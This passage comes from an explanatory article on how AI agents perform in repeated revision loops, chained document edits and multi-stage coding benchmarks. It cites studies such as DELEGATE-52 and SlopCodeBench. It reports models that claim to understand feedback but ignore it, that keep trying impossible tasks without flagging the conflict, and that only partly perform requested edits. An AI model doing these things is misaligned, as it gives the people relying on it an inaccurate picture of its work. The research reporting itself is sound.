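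3. The harness sends this report to the model together with the draft.
4. The model writes a complete new draft, which now mentions spring and has 61 words.
5. The checker reports one word to delete, and the next round begins.

The loop ends with the first draft that meets every requirement, or after eight revisions. The model also receives all its earlier drafts and the reports on them, so this is one growing conversation rather than a series of fresh runs.

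The harness stops at the first correct draft, so the damage rate is zero. If the repair rate were constant and above zero, the loop would eventually solve every problem.

Qwen3 14B's repair rate fell in later rounds. It solved 2.3 per cent of the length tasks with its first draft and 12.7 per cent after three revisions, so it repaired about 3.7 per cent of the unsolved tasks per round. At that rate, it would have solved about 28 per cent after eight revisions, but it reached only 15.6 per cent. In the last four rounds together, it solved less than 2 per cent of the tasks still unsolved.

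### Large differences between models

The table shows the percentage of cases solved within eight revisions by six of the 19 models, including the strongest and the weakest:

| Model | Length | Word placement | Sentences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
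| Qwen3 14B | 15.6 | 43.3 | 70.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol also needed to revise its drafts using the checker's feedback. It solved only 5 per cent of the length tasks on its first draft, 63 per cent after two revisions and 96 per cent after four. With exact feedback, the best models could solve nearly all of these tasks.

Size explains only part of the difference. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher average than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B (72.6 per cent). Prompt format also mattered. In a separate comparison, Llama 3.1 8B solved 48 per cent of the length tasks with a plain-text prompt and 79 per cent with the chat format it was built for.

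A model could also do well because it starts from better drafts. To test this, Jiang and colleagues had different models revise the same drafts in 240 length tasks. When revising drafts by GLM-4 9B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 85 per cent of cases and GLM in 8 per cent. When revising Llama's drafts, Llama succeeded in 76 per cent and GLM in 13 per cent. Llama's lead over the three other models in this test ranged from 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points, so most of the gap came from how the models revised.

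### Requested and actual changes

In length tasks, the size of a revision is easy to compare with the size of the request. Jiang and colleagues asked ten models to lengthen or shorten fixed texts by 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words, and recorded the median change in word count for each request. A response curve plots this change against the requested one, and for a perfect reviser the two would always be equal. Each model's curve had a similar shape on a second set of texts, so it reflects a stable property of the model.

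The shape of the curve affects what happens over several rounds. Let e(t) be the number of words by which draft t exceeds the target, with a negative number for a draft that is too short. If the model always changes the length by g times the requested amount, then

e(t+1) = e(t) − g·e(t) = (1 − g)·e(t).

With g = 1, the model reaches the target in one revision. If g is between 0 and 1, the model under-corrects and approaches the target from one side. If g is between 1 and 2, it over-corrects and alternates between sides of the target, getting closer each time. At g = 2 the error changes sign but stays the same size, and above 2 it grows.

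Texts contain whole words, so the last few steps depend on rounding. The following examples start with a draft that is 20 words too long and round every change down to a whole word:

| The model changes the length by | Words above the target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The requested amount | 20, 0 | Correct after one revision |
| Half of it | 20, 10, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1 | Stuck one word over |
| One and a half times as much | 20, −10, 5, −2, 1, 0 | Correct after five revisions |
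| Twice as much | 20, −20, 20, −20 | Cycle |
| Nothing | 20, 20, 20 | Stuck at the start |

The under-correcting model gets stuck one word from the target because half of one word rounds down to zero. A Kubernetes autoscaler would accept an error this small because of its tolerance band, but this checker accepts only the exact number.

Real models combine these patterns. Qwen3 32B can delete too much when a text is too long and add too little when it is too short. With illustrative values of g = 1.5 for deletions and 0.5 for additions, a draft that starts 20 words over would become 10 words short, then 5, 3, 2 and 1, and stay there. Qwen3 30B-A3B often didn't change the length. Its median change was zero for every request from deleting 10 words to adding 20, and it solved only 15 per cent of the length tasks.

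Training a model to follow instructions can replace one kind of failed revision with another. Jiang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. Before it, Llama 3.1 8B hardly responded to many requests to delete words; afterwards, it mostly responded. For Qwen3 8B, training cut the share of revisions that increased the error from 47 to 14 per cent, but raised the share that left the word count unchanged from 36 to 50 per cent. Part of Qwen's improvement may therefore have come from editing less.

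Gemma 2 9B solved only 30 per cent of the length tasks, even though its median changes were close to the requested ones. A model can be right on average and still miss by a word or two almost every time, or drop a required word while fixing the length.

The curves also predict real loops rather poorly. Using each model's own curve instead of one shared curve reduced the average prediction error from 17.5 to 15.5 words. For six of the nine models in this test, predicting no change was more accurate than using the model's own curve. The curves are more useful for describing the ways a loop can fail than for forecasting what a particular loop will do.

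### Repeated drafts as a warning sign

Most failed loops repeated an earlier draft exactly at some point. This happened in 85 per cent of failures on length tasks, 79 per cent on word-placement tasks and 90 per cent on sentence tasks. Jiang and colleagues counted a loop as ending in a fixed point if its last three drafts were identical, and in a cycle if a sequence of two to four drafts occurred twice in a row at the end.

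| How the failed loops ended | Length (5,272 failures) | Word placement (4,805) | Sentences (2,093) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 55% | 49% | 71% |
| Cycle | 14% | 9% | 8% |
| Some other repetition | 16% | 21% | 11% |
| No repetition | 15% | 21% | 10% |

These patterns cover only eight revisions, so some of the loops might still have changed later. They also differ from the fixed points in the abstract-polishing experiment, where the instructions told the model to leave good sentences alone. Here the model received a list of specific errors and returned the same text anyway. *Feedback Friction* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which models almost always stated that they understood the feedback but then failed to apply the corrections.

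Loops with more repetition were less likely to succeed later. Jiang and colleagues examined length tasks that were still unsolved after four revisions to see which were solved in the next four. After adjusting for the model, the size of the remaining error, the number of missing words and earlier progress, they found that the odds of later success with repetition throughout were 0.047 times the odds with no repetition (95 per cent confidence interval 0.017 to 0.130). If a loop without repetition had a 50 per cent chance of success, an otherwise similar loop with repetition throughout would have a chance of about 4.5 per cent.

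This doesn't prove that repetition causes failure, since both may result from task difficulty that the adjustment missed. The evidence is also limited for the strongest models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash together had only seven unsolved loops with repetition at that point.

Still, a harness can detect an exact repeat with very little computation by storing a hash of each draft, and a repeat is a good reason to stop or change something. Continuing unchanged seldom helps. When Jiang and colleagues let 144 failed loops continue to 32 revisions, 12 succeeded, 113 did not, and 19 ran out of room for the conversation. Ten of the 12 successes came from Llama 3.1 8B.

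### Removing the conversation history

A model may stay stuck because the conversation contains earlier drafts that it can copy. To test this, Jiang and colleagues took length-task loops that had started repeating at the third revision or later and continued each one in two versions. The model kept the whole conversation in one version and received only the task, the current draft and the current report in the other. Everything else was the same, including the number of revisions left.

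The table shows the effect of removing the history, in percentage points, for 83 loops by Llama 3.1 8B and 120 by GLM-4 9B.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Next draft differs from all earlier ones | +42.2 | +49.2 |
| Next edit goes in the right direction | +32.5 | +25.0 |
| Next edit makes the error smaller | +18.1 | +24.2 |
| Loop repeats a draft later on | −33.7 | −27.5 |
| Loop succeeds | +10.8 | +5.0 |

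Removing the history clearly helped the models stop repeating their old drafts, but they still failed in most cases. Llama succeeded in 18 of 83 cases, up from 9, and GLM in 10 of 120, up from 4. Even Llama's gain could be due to chance, with a p-value of 0.064 in one of the two statistical tests. A model that stops copying its old draft may still be no better at hitting an exact word count.

Results for other models and tasks were mixed. In 868 stuck loops by Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 14B and Falcon-H1 7B, removing the history changed the escape rate by −61 to +36 points, depending on the model and task. The success rate changed by −1.4 to +6.2 points, excluding one group of only 11 loops.

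Some of the negative effects arise when the first revision returns the first draft unchanged. The model then has the same draft and report as before, and only the conversation is new. Removing the conversation recreates the input that led to the repetition, so under greedy decoding the model should give the same answer again. Jiang and colleagues found 209 such cases, and the model repeated the draft in 199 of them. Excluding these cases changed the effect on escape for Qwen's sentence tasks from −32 to +13 points.

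This matters for agents that start each run afresh. A fresh run resembles the version without history, so it can keep a model from copying its old attempts. But if a run changed nothing, only random sampling can make the next one turn out differently. When the file stops changing but still fails its check, the harness could raise the temperature, change the instructions or switch to another model.

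A fresh run also receives the failed draft, which can lower its accuracy. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on problems with and without one or two wrong solutions in the input. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong solution lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 52 to 18 per cent. GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed on those problems, but fell from 88 to 82 per cent on 13 problems from the 2025 competition. The effect persisted in the models that were explicitly told the solution was wrong. In a number puzzle, the models' new solutions were also structurally closer to the wrong one than solutions written from scratch were.

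The harness could therefore discard the draft as well. *The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025) found that most of the code models it tested lost 60 to 80 per cent of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. Starting again from only the original problem improved results for most of them. Restarting is easy when the state is one short program. An agent that restarted work on a large repository would lose its useful changes along with the bad ones, and a live system may have no clean starting point to return to.

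Some evidence also supports keeping the conversation history. In *A-ProS* (2026), GPT-4 and GPT-5 solved programming-competition problems with feedback from an automatic judge. They solved 40.4 per cent of a sample of 47 problems with the history and 29.8 per cent without it, and with it they repeated the same kinds of failure about a third as often. The difference in solved problems was not statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction to the results for Llama and GLM. A model can evidently use the history to avoid what has already failed, as well as copy text from it.

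### When no answer exists

Tianbao Zhang (2026), in *Harness as an Asset*, built a task that has no solution, unlike the tasks in the loops so far. A self-driving car is travelling at 120 km/h when heavy rain reduces the range of its sensors to 30 metres. The model has to choose the speed the car should reach after five seconds, within two limits.

The first limit is that the car must be able to stop within 30 metres. Its stopping distance is v² ÷ (2μg), where v is the speed in metres per second, μ = 0.4 describes the grip of the wet road and g = 9.8 is the acceleration due to gravity. This gives a maximum speed of about 55 km/h.

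The second limit stops the car from slowing down by more than 2 metres per second each second, to protect it from being hit from behind. Over five seconds it can lose at most 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h, so its speed must be at least 84 km/h.

Zhang ran GPT-4o-mini on this task 20 times, with five attempts each and an exact error message after every failure. None of the 20 trials settled. In the usual pattern, the model chose 55 km/h, the checker reported that this meant braking too hard, and the model switched to 84 km/h. The car needs about 70 metres to stop at that speed, so the checker rejected it too, and the model returned to 55 km/h. A few attempts used other speeds, such as 70 or 110 km/h, and also failed.

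The checker was always right, and the corrections at 55 and 84 km/h were both sensible responses to its most recent message. But if no speed meets both limits, there is no correct fixed point, and more attempts, better feedback or a stronger reviser cannot raise the repair rate above zero. The only useful result is to detect the contradiction and stop, so that a person can decide which requirement to change.

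Detecting a conflict between two limits on one number takes very little code. The harness calculates both limits and ends the loop if the maximum is below the minimum. Zhang's own system, the Convergent AI Agent Framework (CAAF), stopped on its first pass in all 20 trials where the limits conflicted. It then offers a person options and their trade-offs, such as allowing the car to brake at 3.6 metres per second squared or fitting better sensors. When the sensor range was 90 metres, any speed from 84 to about 95 km/h met both limits, and CAAF found a valid speed in all 20 trials.

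To prevent oscillation, CAAF also locks each requirement once it passes so that later edits cannot break it. This works only if the requirements are compatible. Here, locking a speed of 55 because it satisfies the first limit would make the second limit impossible to satisfy.

Starting afresh could make a contradiction between requirements harder to notice. A fresh run that finds 55 km/h in the file receives only the message about braking, and one that finds 84 km/h receives only the message about stopping distance. Neither run receives both limits unless the harness saves the earlier messages or includes all the requirements in the instructions. GPT-4o-mini had the earlier messages and still did not conclude that the requirements conflict.

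GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so its failure is weak evidence about current models. Zhang also tested newer models on the design of a chemical reactor, where three of the seven limits cannot all be met, although any two of those three can. The reaction needs at least 157 seconds to meet two of them, but the third allows only 120. With an exact checker, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved back and forth between violations in all 20 trials until it ran out of attempts. Claude Opus 4, with extended reasoning, identified the conflict in all 20 trials after about three checks on average, but failed in all 20 without the checker.

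Other tests suggest that agents seldom recognise an impossible task without help. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that agents often continued when they lacked a tool that the task required, and that stopping early would have saved many tokens. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), agents recognised unsolvable planning tasks in only 32 of 360 attempts. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts. In tests like these, a harness could safely stop when an agent declares a task impossible, but it would need its own check to catch most impossible tasks.

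## Documents edited in long chains

The word-count tasks had a checker that compared every draft with fixed requirements, but most office documents have none. When an agent reorganises a ledger, the person who asked for the work may never compare the result with the original line by line. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested what happens to a file after many such edits. They ran 19 models on their test, DELEGATE-52, which covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and music notation.

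### Splitting and merging a ledger

To measure damage automatically, Laban and colleagues use pairs of edits that undo each other. An editor that made no mistakes would end up with the original file, so nobody has to write a correct answer for each edit. They call such a pair a round trip. One of their files is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, and a round trip goes like this:

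1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files, one for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in chronological order.
3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original and gives it a score.
4. The merged ledger, including any mistakes, becomes the starting point for the next pair of edits, such as converting the amounts to euros and back.

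The main experiment chains ten round trips, or 20 edits. Each edit is a fresh run with no record of the earlier ones. The files are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that it doesn't need. Most files have fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the later round trips usually repeat some of the earlier ones.

Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each domain, because a character-by-character comparison would penalise harmless changes. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40, 40 and 20 per cent of the score. Writing "0.2 kg" of butter instead of "200 g" doesn't affect the score, but writing "800 g" lowers it considerably. They tested each program by deleting parts of a document. If K of its N parts were missing, the score could be no higher than 1 − K/N.

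A model could get a perfect score by returning every file unchanged. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review 12,409 edits. It classified 94 per cent as carrying out the instruction at least partly. In 17 per cent, the models had done only part of what was asked. These partial edits may make the scores slightly too high, because a smaller change is easier to undo.

### Scores after 2 and 20 edits

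The table shows the average scores of seven models, in per cent. The last column shows what would remain after 20 edits if every round trip preserved the same share as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 |
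| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | below 0.1 |

Early scores only partly predict later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits, but Kimi finished 16 points ahead. The best and worst models kept their ranks, so a short test can distinguish a strong model from a very weak one.

Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for a domain if it scores at least 98 per cent after 20 edits. Python was the only domain where most models met this threshold, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in only 11 of the 52 domains. The models generally did better on code and on repetitive, structured data than on ordinary prose. The Python score measures whether existing code survives reversible edits, not whether a program stays well organised as agents extend it.

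### Why the loss slows down

If each round trip preserves a share q of what is left, a file retains q^n after n round trips. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, with q = 0.968, a constant rate would leave 0.968^10, or 72 per cent, after ten round trips. It kept 80.9 per cent, and the other 18 models also lost less than a constant rate predicts.

Gemini's losses slowed late. After six round trips its score was 83.9 per cent, close to the 82.3 per cent expected at a constant rate of loss, and it lost only three more points over the last four round trips. GPT-5's losses grew at first, from 8.5 points in the first round trip to 10.6 in the second.

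One likely reason for the slowdown is that some files are much easier to damage than others, like the fragile programs in the bug-fixing example. Suppose four files in five always survive intact, and the fifth keeps 84 per cent of its content in each round trip. The average after one round trip is 96.8 per cent, the same as Gemini's. After ten, the fragile files retain only about 17 per cent of their content, but the overall average is still 83.5 per cent because the other files are undamaged.

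The individual chains fit this explanation fairly well. Laban and colleagues counted a drop of at least ten points in one round trip as a critical failure. Such failures accounted for 86 per cent of Gemini's total loss, yet 62 per cent of its chains never had one. They also became rarer over time. In the first round trip, 6.5 per cent of Gemini's chains had a critical failure, while over the last four round trips combined, only about 9 per cent of the chains without an earlier one did. The smooth decline in the averages therefore comes mostly from sudden large losses at different times in different files, unlike the decline of the README that loses one per cent every night.

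Repeating the same edits probably contributes too. In a separate test on one file per domain, Laban and colleagues repeated a single pair of edits ten times instead of rotating through several. GPT-5.4 finished with 87 per cent, compared with 67 per cent when the edits varied. With the single pair, it lost six points in the first round trip but only about two between the fifth and the tenth. This resembles the abstracts that settled after a few rounds of polishing, except that the file settles in a damaged state. An edit may destroy the parts of a file that the model handles badly, and what remains can then survive the same edit, though a different edit puts other parts at risk.

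A third possible reason is that files get shorter as they lose content, and shorter files suffer less damage. This would matter most for weak models. Deletions caused 70 to 73 per cent of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 per cent for the two Claude models, which mostly kept the content but introduced errors into it.

None of these explanations involves the model restoring anything, and scores kept falling when Laban and colleagues extended the chains to 100 edits for four models. GPT-5.4's score fell from 73 per cent after 20 edits to 66 after 50 and 59 after 100. The chains had run out of new edits long before the 100th, so repeating old ones still caused new damage.

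### No copy of the original

Suppose that during the split, the model copies a payment of $480 as $840. The next run receives a file that lists $840 and an instruction to merge the files by date. Its input doesn't contain the original amount. Even a perfect merge copies $840 into the ledger, and every later run treats that figure as correct.

A Kubernetes controller would recover from a similar error because its target is stored separately from the state it changes. In a chain of edits, the model changes the only record of what the file should contain, so it has no original to correct the file against.

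In the two-state model, each ledger entry has a damage rate above zero and a repair rate close to zero, so the long-run share of correct entries, α ÷ (α + β), is also close to zero. A better language model slows the decline, but the share still ends up close to zero.

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested directly whether an error survives. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters passed on a short work briefing six times, seeing only the previous version each time. After the third version, Zeng replaced the name of one person responsible for a task with a wrong name. Three versions later, the wrong name remained in 83 to 100 per cent of the chains, depending on the message format. Zeng points out that nothing else in the briefing implied the right name, so even a perfect reader could not have restored it.

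Some documents do contain such clues. If a ledger gives a monthly total, an agent could notice that the entries no longer add up to it. The mismatch would reveal an error, but perhaps not which entry was wrong. If a run then changed the total to match the entries, it would remove the last trace of the mistake.

Zeng also found that a strong model hardly damages a short briefing of 12 facts when it only has to pass it on. After six steps, it had preserved at least 97 per cent of the facts in every format, and all of them when it was told to keep names and numbers word for word. The losses in DELEGATE-52 therefore probably have more to do with restructuring long files than with copying. An earlier paper, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), describes chains of translations, which also change the text at every step, and the amount of distortion depended on the languages in between.

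### Tools, file size and irrelevant documents

In Laban and colleagues' main experiment, the models wrote out every changed file in full. When four GPT models were given tools for reading and writing files and running Python code, all four did worse. GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3 per cent and GPT-4.1's from 49.5 to 40.4. The models could have used code to move data instead of retyping it, but GPT-4.1 made only 10 per cent of its edits purely by running code, compared with 45 per cent for GPT-5.4. With tools, the models also processed two to five times as much input.

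The effects of file size and of irrelevant documents grew along the chain:

| GPT-5.4 | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| File of 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| File of 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |
| Main experiment, with irrelevant documents | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Main experiment, without them | 94.7 | 77.8 |

The size test used files from only five domains, all lists of entries that the researchers could shorten without making them incoherent. It also left out the irrelevant documents, so its scores are not directly comparable with the main experiment's. Still, the gap between small and large files grew from 7 points to more than 31, and removing the irrelevant documents made almost no difference at first but added 6 points by the end. A test of only one or two edits would underestimate both effects.

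### Criticism of the test

Commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News argued at length about the paper in May 2026, under the title *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. The software developer Simon Willison objected to the conclusion that tools don't help. The harness had no command for replacing or inserting a passage, so a model could change one line only by writing a program or rewriting the whole file. Coding agents usually have such a command, and Willison expected an experienced engineer to get better results by improving the harness.

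Others on Hacker News disagreed. One developer of coding tools doubted that current models are any more accurate when they replace passages than when they rewrite whole files. Another commenter reported that Claude Code, which has an editing command, still loses code comments when it moves part of a function to another file.

Willison's point is strongest for small changes, because a harness that replaces one passage leaves the rest of the file unchanged. But many DELEGATE-52 tasks affect most of the file. Splitting a ledger by category, for example, moves every entry, so a replacement command has no obvious advantage over writing new files. Editing in small pieces also does not protect a file from bad decisions, since it led to more cycles than whole-file editing in Wang-Lin's bug-fixing experiments.

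Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* replies that DELEGATE-52 is a stress test and that its harness does not represent commercial systems. It says such systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and tools built for a particular kind of document. This is plausible, but the note gives no measurements of how much these methods help. In the experiment, the model never learns its score, no verifier rejects bad edits, and no person looks at the file between steps.

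The pairs of edits are also artificial, since people seldom ask an agent to split a ledger and then put it back together. Laban and colleagues had to leave out tasks that cannot be undone, such as summarising a report, and for some others they told the model to record details such as the original order of the sections in an extra file. The score cannot show which of the two edits caused an error, and a poor first edit can go unnoticed if it is easy to reverse. The results therefore measure how well content survives editing, and are weak evidence of whether the edits were good. The study had no human editors for comparison, so it is unclear how much a person would lose on the same tasks.

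All 19 models were released by March 2026. GPT-4o, from November 2024, finished with 14.7 per cent, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, finished with 71.5 per cent, so current models probably lose less. They still cannot recover what an earlier run lost unless the harness gives them the original or some other reference.

### Protecting the stored data

The simplest protection is to save the original where the agent cannot change it. After each edit, a harness could then compare the new version with the original on properties that should stay the same. For example, splitting a ledger should not change the number of entries or their total. Comparing the number of entries would catch most deletions, and comparing the totals would catch a single wrong amount, but neither would catch an expense in the wrong category.

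Checking each change before saving it can also help. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) covers agents that update stored facts, some of which depend on others. Of 130 updates that a DeepSeek model proposed, 13 introduced new errors when the harness accepted everything, compared with five when the harness checked each item against the facts already saved. Such checks can hold back useful changes.

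In *PRECEPT* (2026), a language model maintains a library of security advice for coding agents, and the system restricts how the model can edit it. The model must specify what to change, and the harness applies an edit only if the text to be replaced is still there. This prevents the model from accidentally rewording other passages, though the new text may still be wrong. The harness also records every revision from the first version onwards, so a person can trace each piece of advice back to its source.

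The best evidence for keeping a separate copy comes from *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026), which compares two versions of an agent that finds flights people can book with airline points. In the first, the model receives the table of flights, writes out a new table after each request, such as "only afternoon departures", and bases its next answer on that new table. In the second, the harness stores the search results once. The model writes only the filter conditions, and an ordinary program applies them to the stored records.

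With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the first version answered 45.7 per cent of requests entirely correctly, and the second answered 92.3 per cent entirely correctly. In the first version, errors carried over from one answer to the next. In the second, a misunderstood request could result in the wrong flights being selected, but could not change a price or departure time in the stored data.

The size of the table mattered more than the number of requests. When Hoang gave the model the first 5 rows of a table, the first version was right in 83 per cent of runs, but with the first 100 rows it was right in only 6 per cent. The second version was right every time. Hoang had expected errors to build up faster as a conversation went on, but found no sign of this, partly because the first version failed so often at the start that it had little room to get worse.

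The comparison does not separate the benefit of the stored copy from the benefit of filtering with a program. Filtering flights is also easier to automate than most editing, because it never changes the data. For the Hack Club ledger, the model could assign a category to each entry, and a script could copy the entries into the matching files. The model might still put a payment in the wrong category, but it would not need to retype the amount.

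## Code that agents extend over many specifications

In the document chains, the ledger's content was supposed to stay the same, so a program could compare it with the original. Software has to change as people request new features, so there is no fixed original to compare it with. Each feature builds on code from earlier runs, and a design that suits the first request may cause problems by the fifth.

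*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on 36 programming problems of this kind. Each problem is divided into three to eight stages, called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At each checkpoint, the agent starts a fresh run with a new specification and the files it left at the previous one. It never sees the tests or their results. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design and then has to build on it at later checkpoints.

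### From one programming language to six

One problem asks for a tool that searches source code:

1. The tool searches Python files for an exact text, such as "TODO:", or for a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns.
2. It also searches JavaScript and C++ files.
3. It accepts patterns that follow the structure of code. A placeholder such as $X stands for any single code element, and if $X appears twice, both places must contain the same text.
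4. It accepts rules that select particular parts of the code, and it can fix what it finds.
5. It supports Go, Rust and Java too.

An agent could pass the first checkpoint with Python-specific code throughout, but it would have to rewrite much of it at the second and fifth. If it kept the language-specific parts separate from the start, it could mostly add a new part for each language. In one solution, the function that finds matches had grown to 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint, with branches for every kind of rule.

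### Strict, isolated and core scores

Each checkpoint has core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows, and others for unusual input and errors. From the second checkpoint on, all tests from earlier checkpoints run again. A checkpoint is strictly solved if every test passes, including the earlier ones. The isolated score excludes the earlier tests, and the core score counts only the new core tests.

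Suppose the search tool mishandles empty C++ files and so fails one of the further tests at checkpoint 2, and no later run fixes the bug. At checkpoint 5, the tool also fails a core test for Rust.

| Checkpoint | New failure | Strict | Isolated | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Solved | Solved | Solved |
| 2 | Empty C++ files | Failed | Failed | Solved |
| 3 | None | Failed | Solved | Solved |
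| 4 | None | Failed | Solved | Solved |
| 5 | Rust search | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The agent fails the strict score at checkpoints 3 and 4 because of the mistake with empty files, although all the new features there work. The isolated score can still reflect some old mistakes, because a new feature can fail if it relies on faulty code.

### Structural erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues also measure the code itself. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity held in functions that are already complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function. A function without branches has a CC of 1, and each simple "if" adds 1. The "mass" of a function f is

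mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f),

and

erosion = mass of all functions with CC above 10 ÷ mass of all functions.

For a toy program with three functions, the calculation looks like this:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the rules | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Find matches | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |
| Print a match | 2 | 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

Only "Find matches" has a CC above 10, so erosion is 72 ÷ 90 = 0.80. If an agent split that function into two with CCs of 6 and 7, erosion would fall to zero. Removing two branches from it would have the same effect, so a small edit can change the score a lot in a small program.

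Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of needless code, such as a variable used only once. If 50 lines of a 200-line program match a pattern, 30 are duplicates and 10 are both, verbosity is (50 + 30 − 10) ÷ 200 = 0.35. The patterns come partly from wasteful code that agents wrote, so they may detect needless code by agents better than needless code by people.

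### More cost for smaller changes

No model solved any problem at every checkpoint. The table shows three of the 15 models, followed by three newer ones from Snorkel AI's leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, as of November 2026. The company helps fund the benchmark.

| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 | $0.34 |
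| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 | $3.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (medium effort) | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| GPT-6 Astra (highest effort) | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |

Among the original 15 models, erosion rose between the first and last checkpoints in 77 per cent of trajectories (one model's path through one problem), and verbosity rose in 75.5 per cent. The average number of functions with a CC of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Verbosity grew mostly because duplicated code nearly doubled, while the density of the needless patterns hardly changed.

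In Claude Opus 4.7's solution to a problem about managing computing resources, for example, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its cyclomatic complexity (CC) rose from 13 to 92. The function first used a standard Python library to read the options that a user types, but by the end it used its own loop instead. The loop handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches, although a short shared function could have handled all seven.

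The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the first to the last, although the agents were changing a much smaller share of the code by then. The core score fell from 64.6 to 35.5 per cent. Some of this fall may be because later specifications are harder.

The newer models have raised the best strict score only from 29 checkpoints to 32. The low scores may be partly due to gaps in the specifications, since agents have to work out some edge cases themselves. Cleaner code did not always score better. At its highest effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 had an erosion of 0.50 instead of 0.70, but its strict score was also lower, at 12.8 per cent instead of 14.3. The leaderboard reports only averages over all checkpoints, so it is unclear whether the newer models' code also decays more slowly.

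### Comparison with human repositories

Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks, to see how human code compares. They sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each repository's history.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
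| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

The difference in level is large and hardly depends on how popular a repository is. But human code also tends to become more verbose, almost as often as agents' code does. The rates of change are hard to compare because a step for an agent is a whole new specification, while a step for a repository is the gap between two sampled commits, which may contain one small fix or months of work. The agents also started with an empty folder, whereas in a mature project with a million lines, one new feature can barely change either score.

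AI tools may have helped write some of the newer human code. In the 321 repositories with enough commits both before and after January 2024, erosion typically rose by 0.014 between the two periods and verbosity by 0.002, so such help makes little difference to the comparison.

A high verbosity score does not always mean that code has been neglected. Hugging Face's transformers repository scores 0.45, about the same as the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

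### Instructions about quality

The standard prompt told agents to implement the specification in full and added, "That is all you need to do." Orlanski and colleagues therefore tested two prompts that also asked for good code. One listed habits to avoid, including large functions, heavy nesting and needless checks. The other told the agent to plan first, write a simple solution and then tidy it.

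With the list of bad habits, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but its strict score also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent, or from 29 checkpoints to 18. Across the three models, the list lowered the strict score by an average of 2.4 percentage points and the planning prompt by 3.6. Both prompts raised costs by about 12 per cent. Each model ran only once with each prompt, so part of the drop in correctness may be chance.

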